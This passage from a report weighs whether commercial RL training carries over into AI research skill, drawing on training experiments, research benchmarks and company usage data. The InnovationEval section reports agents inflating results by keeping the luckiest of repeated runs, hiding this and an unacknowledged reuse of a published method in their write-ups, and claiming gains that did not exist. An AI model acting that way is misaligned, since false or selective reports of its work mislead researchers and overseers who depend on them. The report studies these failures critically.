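The training may also have included some programming practice. The task collection included typing commands in a terminal, which is how coding agents do much of their work. An agent that learned to search files efficiently while preparing a report would also do better in a software project. That skill would be useful to an AI company, but it is narrower than judgement or planning.

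The effort floor may also partly explain the gains, since it directly rewarded tool use and finishing normally, and a model that gives up less often will solve more problems of any kind. The researchers did not train a copy without the floor, which would have tested this. However, the floor did not reward testing or reading the right files, so persistence alone is a poor explanation for the changes in how the model worked.

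Ritchie and colleagues also did not train a comparison copy of the model on the same amount of software engineering, so nobody knows whether training on 363 office tasks helps as much as training on 300 coding tasks or only 30.

### Software tasks and finishing the job

The October experiment tested transfer between more similar tasks, from software tasks to harder and longer ones. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights, on 1,000 changes to real software projects and 700 command-line tasks. They used RL alone, without demonstrations from another model, so imitation cannot explain the result. The reward was the partial credit described earlier, with a score of zero for any project change that broke an existing feature.

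| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (large new features) | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

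All six scores rose, though three of the intervals include zero. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the six scores cover five separate sets of tasks. The pooled average gain across those five is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gain also holds on the three sets released after Surge AI had collected its training tasks.

SWE-Marathon is the most relevant to long research projects. It asks for whole systems, such as a working copy of a commercial product, and allows up to ten hours for some tasks that might take an expert 400 hours. None of the training tasks were that long. Patel doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones, and if he is right, the model should have improved little here. It went from one success to five. This is some evidence against his view, but it rests on only four additional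 successes, and little of it would remain if two of them were luck.

The trained model's attempts show what Mehta and colleagues mean by saying it learned "a way of finishing work". One task was to add a feature to FastAPI, a tool for building web services, that met 20 requirements. Requirement 18 was for an object that records activity and has two functions attached to it, one to report the statistics and one to reset them. The original model wrote both functions correctly but placed them beside the object instead of attaching them to it. It passed 121 of 137 tests. The other 16 failed because the functions were not attached to the object as the instructions required, so the whole task counted as a failure.

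The trained model attached the functions to the object and passed all 137 tests. It kept track of one requirement from the instructions through to the finished code, which took no more knowledge of web services than the original model had. During training, missing a similar requirement would have earned 0.88 instead of 1, and the update would have favoured any other attempts at the same task that scored 1.

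Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were of this kind. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke none of the existing features. A little more care can raise a model's score a lot when it is this close to succeeding, but would help much less on work where it fails because it lacks a good idea.

In another case, closer to scientific work, the task was to write a program that solves equations in two dimensions, without access to a reference answer. The original model wrongly assumed that the problem was one-dimensional, then tested its program on data built from the same assumption, so the test could not reveal the error. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out a problem with that solution, and used the problem as an independent test of whether its program found the right answer. This exposed a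 fault in the program before the model submitted it. Researchers do something similar when they plant a known effect in artificial data to see whether an analysis can detect it.

Checking improved even though attempts became shorter. On DeepSWE, the median attempt fell from 150 steps before training to 98 after, and on Terminal-Bench 3 it fell from 102 to 78. The support-trained model, by contrast, took more turns on Toolathlon.

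Coding training raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 4.7 points, and office training raised Qwen3.5's by 5.8. Because Kimi started much higher, its smaller gain removed a larger share of its remaining failures, about 12% compared with about 7% for Qwen3.5. The models and training differed too much for this to measure the value of a coding task against an office task, but it suggests that the office result was not trivially small.

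Surge AI, which sells this kind of task, ran all three experiments and reports a single training run for each model. It has little commercial reason to publish failed runs, so outsiders can't tell how many others it tried. The same researchers also chose the examples of improved behaviour. Results from companies with different interests are therefore especially useful.

### Business problems with known solutions

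In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated business tasks at Alibaba for one to three cents each. Their system first solves a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order. A language model then turns the problem into a workplace scenario with tools. Because the solution is already known, no expert has to write a checklist.

One environment is a hardware warehouse that orders three components over six days. A truck carries at most six units a day, unsold stock carries over, and the published forecasts may be wrong. The agent can pay attention to the forecasts or use a tool to reveal the real demand for a component. Its score is

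score = (*u* − *u*₀) / (*u*\* − *u*₀)

where *u* is the agent's profit, *u*₀ is the profit from a simple default plan and *u*\* is the best possible profit. Scores below 0 count as 0. In the warehouse, the default earns 22.74 and the best plan 45.01, so an agent that earned 38 would score about 0.69.

Shen and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on 2,200 such environments, covering stock ordering, delivery routes and negotiation. They then tested it on five kinds of problem in three forms. Only two of the five, stock ordering and delivery routes, had appeared in training.

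| Form of the problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem in the prompt, with one answer to give | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Decisions made step by step, with all the numbers given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Decisions made step by step, with the numbers to be found | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The original model could solve nearly all the problems on paper but did badly when it had to carry out a solution over time. In one seven-day task, it picked the best purchases for each day separately and spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three days. The trained model planned all seven days before buying anything. The two models had nearly the same mathematical knowledge, so most of the improvement must have come from applying it better over a series of decisions. This experiment separates knowledge from execution more clearly than the Surge AI experiments do.

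The improvement also carried over to outside tests. The average of ten function-calling scores rose from 61.25% to 64.08%, and a trip-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794, though on only 20 tasks. In a simulated online shop that runs for 365 days, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844. Those runs lasted more than 1,100 turns each, compared with an average of about 60 in the generated environments. But several of the same researchers built the shop benchmark, so it is less independent than the other two.

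Shen and colleagues also ran a comparison that the Surge AI experiments lack. They trained another copy of the model, for the same number of updates, on 2,200 tasks from EnvScaler, an existing collection of generated workplace environments. That copy improved at trip planning, to 0.753, but its function-calling average fell to 58.56%, and its average shop balance barely changed. Both collections contain tools, databases and long tasks, so those features are not enough to guarantee transfer. The comparison used only one training run per collection, but the result fits the losses that other researchers found after training in small environments.

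### Tool use in a longer training programme

Commercial models go through many kinds of training in sequence. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon took a pretrained model with 106 billion weights through eight stages of training. The fifth stage was RL on about 2,000 tool-use tasks in artificial applications, such as making a playlist in a music service.

That stage raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a test of work with real software tools, from 35.0% to 42.8%, and the score on τ²-Bench Retail from 74.0% to 83.8%. Scores in mathematics, science, coding exercises and following instructions held steady or rose by up to three points. These small rises may be noise, since the same version of the model scored 71.1% and 73.4% on the science test in two evaluations. There was no sign that practice with tools had damaged other skills, perhaps because the earlier stages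 had already trained them thoroughly.

A sixth stage trained the model on about 4,000 software and command-line tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8%, then returned to 65.6% by the end of the eighth stage. Chang and colleagues stopped the coding stage when it had used its allotted compute, so the small gain is a poor guide to what longer training would achieve. They did not test the model on this benchmark before the tool-use stage, so their results cannot confirm or contradict Surge AI's finding that training on office work improves software engineering.

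The Amazon and Alibaba results support Surge AI's claim that practice in artificial workplaces can improve a model's performance with unfamiliar tools and over longer tasks. Neither team tested its more surprising claim, that training without software engineering improves a model's work on real software projects, so that claim still depends on one training run.

### Scores on machine-learning tasks

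Only the Corecraft experiment produced a separate score for tasks connected with machine learning. Twelve of Toolathlon's 108 tasks are in a category covering research and machine-learning datasets. The model trained on customer-support work passed 7 of 36 attempts at these tasks (19.4%), below its 25.6% average across the benchmark. It solved three of the twelve at least once. The researchers did not publish the model's score in this category before that training, so the result doesn't show how the training affected its performance on these tasks.

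SWE-Marathon and the later versions of Terminal-Bench also contain machine-learning tasks, but Mehta and colleagues report only overall scores for these benchmarks. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks across all subjects, so even a breakdown by subject would provide little evidence about machine-learning ability. The researchers did not have the chip needed for one of the 20 tasks and counted it as a failure for both models.

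### Which skills carried over

The evidence for transfer from commercial work is strongest for checking. The office-trained model tested its software far more often, a result measured across every problem on the benchmark. Care in meeting requirements and finishing work also improved, but the evidence comes mostly from the coding experiment, where the model practised and was tested on the same broad kind of work. Ritchie and colleagues have only selected cases as evidence on keeping to a goal under pressure, because they found no good way to count it automatically.

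An AI researcher needs all of these skills. An agent that checks its data loader, follows the whole experimental plan and notices an unfair comparison will waste fewer expensive runs. But these skills are for carrying out research, and they are most useful when someone has already decided what to do.

Shen and colleagues' generated problems tested choosing under uncertainty only in a limited way. In one kind, the agent pays to inspect options and must decide when to stop and choose. On one such problem, the original model inspected all 14 options and lost money, while the trained model stopped after eight, made the same choice and earned a profit. But the average score on this kind of problem rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, one of the smallest gains in the study. Scores rose much more, from 0.350 to 0.767, on a related kind where the agent cannot return to an option it has passed over. In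 both kinds, paying to inspect an option reveals its exact value, whereas a pilot experiment gives a researcher only a noisy hint.

None of these experiments tested whether commercial training makes agents better at choosing research questions, because someone else had set the goal of every task. They also didn't test whether it helps agents interpret ambiguous results, such as a method that helps on two datasets and hurts on a third. The equation-solving task came closest, because the model had to check whether its own result was wrong, but that task had a correct answer and a well-designed check could find the error. When a research result is ambiguous, an agent may run every appropriate check and still have to decide whether to spend another month on the idea.

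## Tests of commercial models on AI research

The models that AI companies sell for office work, customer support and programming have probably had far more commercial training than any model in the published experiments. Outside researchers can test these models on AI research tasks, but they cannot tell from the results how much the commercial training helped. The companies keep their training data secret, and a company that hopes to automate its own research has a good reason to include research tasks in that data. Outside researchers also have no version of the same model without the commercial training to compare it with.

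A low score on a research test is easier to interpret than a high one, because a model's score reflects the combined effect of its pretraining, its commercial training and any research training it has had. A low score means that all of these together were not enough for the tasks tested. Transcripts of the attempts also show which skills are still weak in models trained extensively on paid work.

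### Improving a working system

On 2 December 2026, Yi and Gosai published RSI Bench results for 13 leading models. Each model made three attempts at each of 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and building better evaluators. The model starts with a working baseline and has up to 12 H100-hours to improve it. It can check its progress on validation data any number of times, but it is scored on a hidden test. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the model closes.

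OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra closed the most of the gap, 29.7% on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each closed about a quarter. Agents made real progress on infrastructure (the software that trains and runs models) and on post-training (the stages after pretraining, such as RL). They barely improved pretraining, where no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

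The scoring may exaggerate the agents' weakness in pretraining. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score, but no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose a pretraining task starts at a loss of 4.00, and the best possible method would reach 3.40. An agent that reaches 3.50 has made five-sixths of the possible improvement but only 12.5% of the progress to zero. If the pretraining tasks use this scale, a score of 6.2% could reflect a useful discovery.

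Scale's task selection also keeps scores down, because a proposal has to leave plenty of room for improvement and the final reviewers check that the task is still hard for leading models. The average is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how close AI research is to full automation. There is also no human score, so nobody knows whether a good researcher with 12 GPU-hours would close 20% of the gap or 60%.

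Scores on benchmarks like this can rise quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6 on METR's older set of seven research-engineering environments. But the tasks are still tiny by industrial standards. OpenRSI has proposed a post-training task that uses 20,864 H100-hours per run, over 1,700 times the RSI Bench limit.

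Chi and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether agents can redesign the algorithm that trains a model. They used ten research projects, each built around a different family of training algorithm. Most submissions did not change how the model learns. Those that did scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Changing the algorithm may have caused the higher scores, or the stronger agents may have been more likely to try it.

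### Rediscovering a published method

An agent can score well on RSI Bench by applying known techniques. InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) tests whether an agent can find a new one. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

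On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from changes the task did not permit. Comparing scores after similar training times and counting only the permitted improvement reduced the figure to 15%. To illustrate the effect of training time with invented numbers, suppose that in ten hours the baseline reaches 50% accuracy and SDPO reaches 70%. A method that reaches 57% after fifteen hours seems to achieve 35% of the gain, but if it had reached only 53% by the tenth hour, the fair figure is 15%. Even Sol's 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that it had access to.

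Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the agent reported one in its write-up. Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating near-identical runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person would have to check everything the agents reported.

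Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so testing them helps to separate having an idea from carrying it out. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up, but it still fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

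The models therefore struggle partly with execution, which includes the checking and persistence that improved in Surge AI's experiments. More training of that kind might help a model that already has a good idea, although these models have presumably had a lot of such training.

InnovationEval sets a high standard because Owen and Bye chose a project that had already succeeded. Many human teams use as much computing on an idea and find nothing worth publishing. The test also covers only one paper, so the 15% might have been much higher or lower with a different one.

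### Experimental judgement without the coding

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found much stronger performance when they tested only how well models design and interpret experiments. The model under test describes each experiment in words and reads a report of the results, while another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. There are eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data, and each attempt is limited to 40 H100-hours and five days. They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding model and had the same budgets. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

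The compute multiplier measures a model's judgement by how much computing it saves. If a human expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months and is not accelerating. Models have become much quicker at finding improvements that an expert would find, but the best results they can reach have improved more slowly.

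Opus 5.5 beat the experts here but closed only about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench. These results are compatible because the first compares the model with a person and the second compares it with the best theoretical score. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with little noise and scores that usually arrive within ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, so that the model had to build its own measure of progress, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, but most real research also lacks a clear score.

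Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components.

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The model still beat the expert standard on average, with a multiplier of 1.68, although the interval around that figure includes 1.

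### How research agents fail

The agent in the 2026 study of two unpublished papers had a harder assignment than any of these because it had to turn a broad question into a finished paper. The papers' own authors graded its work 2 and 1 out of 6. According to *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, the two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a kind of neural network. The agent ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing unused.

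MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) lists further faults, including poor judgement of what is worth publishing and a tendency to drift from instructions. These faults and those found in the other tests involve all five general skills that commercial training might teach.

| Skill | Failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the right goal | Misjudged what would count as a publishable result | Two unpublished papers |
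| Planning | Bundled several training runs into one experiment, so seldom dropped an idea partway | TasteVal |
| Keeping to the goal | Stopped before using the available time | RSI Bench |
| Checking results | Reported the luckiest of several similar runs | InnovationEval |
| Choosing under uncertainty | Stayed with a failing approach, or abandoned a good one after a few bad results | Two unpublished papers; InnovationEval |

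These failures count against the hypothesis that commercial training teaches research skills. An office agent that stops early or trusts a faulty result will annoy customers, so companies have surely trained their models to avoid both. Either that training has not worked well enough, or the habits do not carry over reliably to long experiments. The problem has persisted since *InnovatorBench*, an earlier test of models such as GPT-5, in which agents were impatient, managed their computing badly and relied too much on templates.

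Models may already have some of the missing skill but not use it. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had either produced 200,000 tokens or received its results. It then commonly predicted results and wrote down what would make it stop an experiment. Its multiplier rose by 38%, although the interval includes no gain. Some researchers criticized the test on unpublished papers on similar grounds, arguing that software that constrained the model more firmly would have prevented some of its mistakes. If they are right, companies could fix part of the problem without new training data.

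### The same models on software and office work

Commercial models do well on many software benchmarks. Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro problems, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder set of command-line tasks, MindStudio reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

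Office and freelance work is further from solved. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards for human staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the available marks. The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, and counts a project as a success only if human judges consider the work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects.

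| Model | AI research | Software | Office or freelance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% of the gap (RSI Bench) | 57.9% (Terminal-Bench 4) | 65% (Epoch AI's tasks) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.68 times the expert's efficiency (TasteVal) | 55.8% (Terminal-Bench 4) | 65% (Epoch AI's tasks) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of the paper's gain (InnovationEval) | 37.3% (Terminal-Bench 4) | (no score) |
| Fable 5 | No real gain (InnovationEval) | 80.3% (SWE-Bench Pro) | 15.8% (Remote Labor Index) |

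The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so the difference between them can't be read as a failure of transfer. A software task usually counts as solved or unsolved, while RSI Bench measures the size of an improvement. Minxuan Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, shows how much this choice matters. The ten best agents on a set of programming contests had different contest scores, but they tied when graded only on whether they beat the median human. If RSI Bench gave full marks for any improvement on the baseline, its scores would probably be much closer to the software scores.

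The office results also suggest that models score poorly on research partly because they have not yet learned the commercial skills they would need to transfer. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the summary on its *Our latest work* page. Commercial training may therefore help more with research once models have mastered the commercial work.

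### One general score

Models that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others. Epoch AI has published analyses in which a single general factor accounts for a large share of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this regularity to combine many benchmarks into one number. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

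*C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, and in its November 2026 newsletter it reports a record 174 for Fable 5.2.

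Experimental judgement closely tracks ECI. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted compute multipliers against ECI and found that two straight lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for later models, accounted for 95% of the variation. They suggest that companies may not yet train for this kind of judgement directly. If so, it would be a by-product of general improvement, which would support the transfer hypothesis.

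A correlation between models' scores on office tasks and research tasks is poor evidence of transfer. Suppose a company trains each release on additional tasks of both kinds, and neither kind helps with the other. Over five releases, the office scores might be 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and the research scores 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The scores correlate perfectly, although there is no transfer. Larger models and better pretraining can also raise both scores without either skill contributing to the other.

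The change at GPT-5.2 is a further reason for caution. Before GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. If judgement came only from general capability, there would be no obvious reason for the relationship to change so abruptly in December 2025. Companies may have started training on research tasks around then, or given their models much longer tasks of every kind. Or models may have needed to reach a certain level of capability before they could learn from a series of experiments. The scores fit all of these explanations, and only the companies know what they changed.

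### Why mathematics has moved faster

Scores in mathematics are much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. The same model closed about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench. Part of the difference comes from the scales, since a mathematics problem has an answer that a model can reach, while the best possible score on a research task may be unattainable. Part also comes from the resources needed to find out whether an idea is right.

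Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs in a formal language and only one is correct. A proof checker can find it at little cost and reject the other 999. Now suppose the model proposes 1,000 training methods, of which one lowers the loss by as much as the standard deviation between runs and the rest do nothing. If each method gets a single run, the useful one will rank first only about 2% of the time, because the luckiest of the useless methods will usually score more than three standard deviations better than average. Running every method ten times raises the chance to about a half. At 12 GPU-hours a run and $2.95 per GPU-hour, those 10,000 runs would cost $354,000. Repeating only the promising runs would cost less, but still far more than checking a proof.

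Being able to check answers easily also helps in training, so the mathematical results show how far models can go with plenty of accurate feedback. Whether the resulting skill transfers is a separate question, and in the small training experiments, practice at mathematics barely improved performance in most other subjects.

Scores on RSI Bench roughly fit this explanation. Agents do well on infrastructure, where a program can often measure within minutes whether new code runs faster. They do worst on pretraining, where a reliable comparison may take several long runs and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

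## Records from inside AI companies

Benchmarks test agents on prepared questions and score their answers. AI companies can also watch their agents do messier work in private codebases, for researchers who need the results. They also know what training data they buy and which skills it improves. They publish a good deal about their agents' performance but very little about their training data.

### How OpenAI estimates success

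In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

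A September post by OpenAI describes an earlier version of the method. An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take to do them. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points representing fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort a success rate considerably. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 could be either. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases probably include many that depend on judgement, such as whether an agent was right to drop an idea, so excluding them makes the estimate most informative about engineering. A classifier can also count a task as a success because of an agent's false report, and agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval wrote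 several such reports.

OpenAI changed the method for November and warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. A change in the mix of tasks could account for the whole improvement. For example, if agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would raise their overall success rate from 23% to 46%. But OpenAI's September data suggests that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would tend to lower the success rate. So the agents have probably improved, though by an unknown amount.

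The company's figures also warrant caution because they partly reflect human help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures include only unaided successes, so they better measure what agents can do alone, but researchers still chose the tasks and wrote the instructions.

### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

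Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. Serving code is a specialised field in which programs must be both correct and very fast across many chips, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, interprets the 25% figure too broadly as a weakness in core software engineering.

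A shortage of public data does not explain this difference. Open-source projects have published a lot of serving code, while few people have published records of monitoring a training run. If public data determined the results, agents should have done better at the coding than at the monitoring.

Difficulty is a better explanation. Someone monitoring a run has to notice that something is wrong, while someone writing serving code has to produce a change that works with everything around it. Monitoring may also look easier than it is. If 70 of 100 runs are healthy, an agent that passes all of them but catches only 9 of the 30 faulty ones would score 79% while missing most of the problems. The two kinds of task may also differ in length.

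OpenAI's private data could still have contributed. Its computers log every run, including whether it later crashed, so the company could easily turn old runs into monitoring exercises with known answers, but it would have to write and test serving tasks one by one. The spread across tasks is consistent with differences in difficulty and perhaps in the amount of private data, and outsiders can't separate the two. Transfer could also explain some of the spread, since software companies pay people to watch servers for faults, which is similar to monitoring runs.

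OpenAI's staff also report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Public text contains little about these systems, so the agents may be applying general debugging skill to code and documentation they read during the session, or OpenAI may have trained them on internal material.

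If they are applying general debugging skill, it probably comes largely from software engineering. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, which the company also sells, and that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Any training that makes Codex better at customers' code is therefore likely to help OpenAI's researchers too. But that benefit would come from shared coding knowledge, which the transfer hypothesis sets aside. It does not show that training on office work or customer support would help.

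### Why short tasks also fail

Agents inside companies are much less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark and in real work. For the best models at the start of September, Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours. The figure is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam matched the models more closely, the benchmark figures were still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

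These gaps suggest that skill at tasks with clear instructions and automatic graders carries over poorly to everyday research work. Most RL environments have the same features, so practice in them may not be enough to prepare an agent for that work. However, critics of Naam's comparison point out that some real requests are impossible, while benchmark designers remove impossible tasks. A researcher may also leave out a fact that the agent needs. Failures of either kind are weak evidence about the agent's skill.

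Comparing the 12-minute figure with OpenAI's success rates shows that success falls much more slowly with task length than it would if mistakes simply accumulated, which is a clue to why agents fail. An agent with a constant 20% chance of failing in every 12 minutes of work would complete a three-hour task only 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% of the time. OpenAI estimates a 46% success rate for tasks of two to four hours.

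This pattern suggests that agents find some short tasks hard and can manage some long ones. If so, training agents to keep going for longer would fix only some of their failures. Fixing the rest would require knowledge or judgement specific to the task. However, errors in the estimated times could produce part of the pattern, because some tasks could be misclassified as short or long.

### Judgement and ideas

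According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI also interviewed its researchers, who criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". For GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with the sample of ideas OpenAI asked about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released soon afterwards, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

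The contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is the most direct evidence in OpenAI's records that agents can help with the part of research that has the least training data, but it is weak evidence. An agent can contribute to an insight by running a surprising experiment, suggesting what to test or explaining the result, and these require different skills. Even if the agent had the idea itself, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had been trained on research problems.

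Researchers clearly find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These figures measure use and enthusiasm. Spending can also rise because prices change, models are more expensive, or agents write more.

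People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a wider survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI tools had made them three times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions.

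The number of experiments reflects research output more directly than money or opinions do. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) observes that experiments per OpenAI researcher had almost levelled off by November, although agent use had grown about tenfold since July. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large speed-up from AI. But a shortage of chips could also limit the number of experiments, and better design could make each one more useful.

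### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights each task by the time people spend on that work, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

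OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is an estimated share of all the work, including work that nobody delegates. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half alone, the agents would have completed 23% of all the work. The two companies' figures could therefore describe similar agents.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. That takes checking and persistence, the skills that improved most clearly in Surge AI's experiments. But repairing a pipeline is ordinary software engineering, so the example does not show that Claude learned those skills from any other kind of work.

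Anthropic also reported, in a post on recursive self-improvement, that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption is doubtful because agents can write long code where short code would do. For example, after Surge AI's office training, a model added nearly three-quarters less code per task and succeeded more often.

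### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access than other outsiders. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

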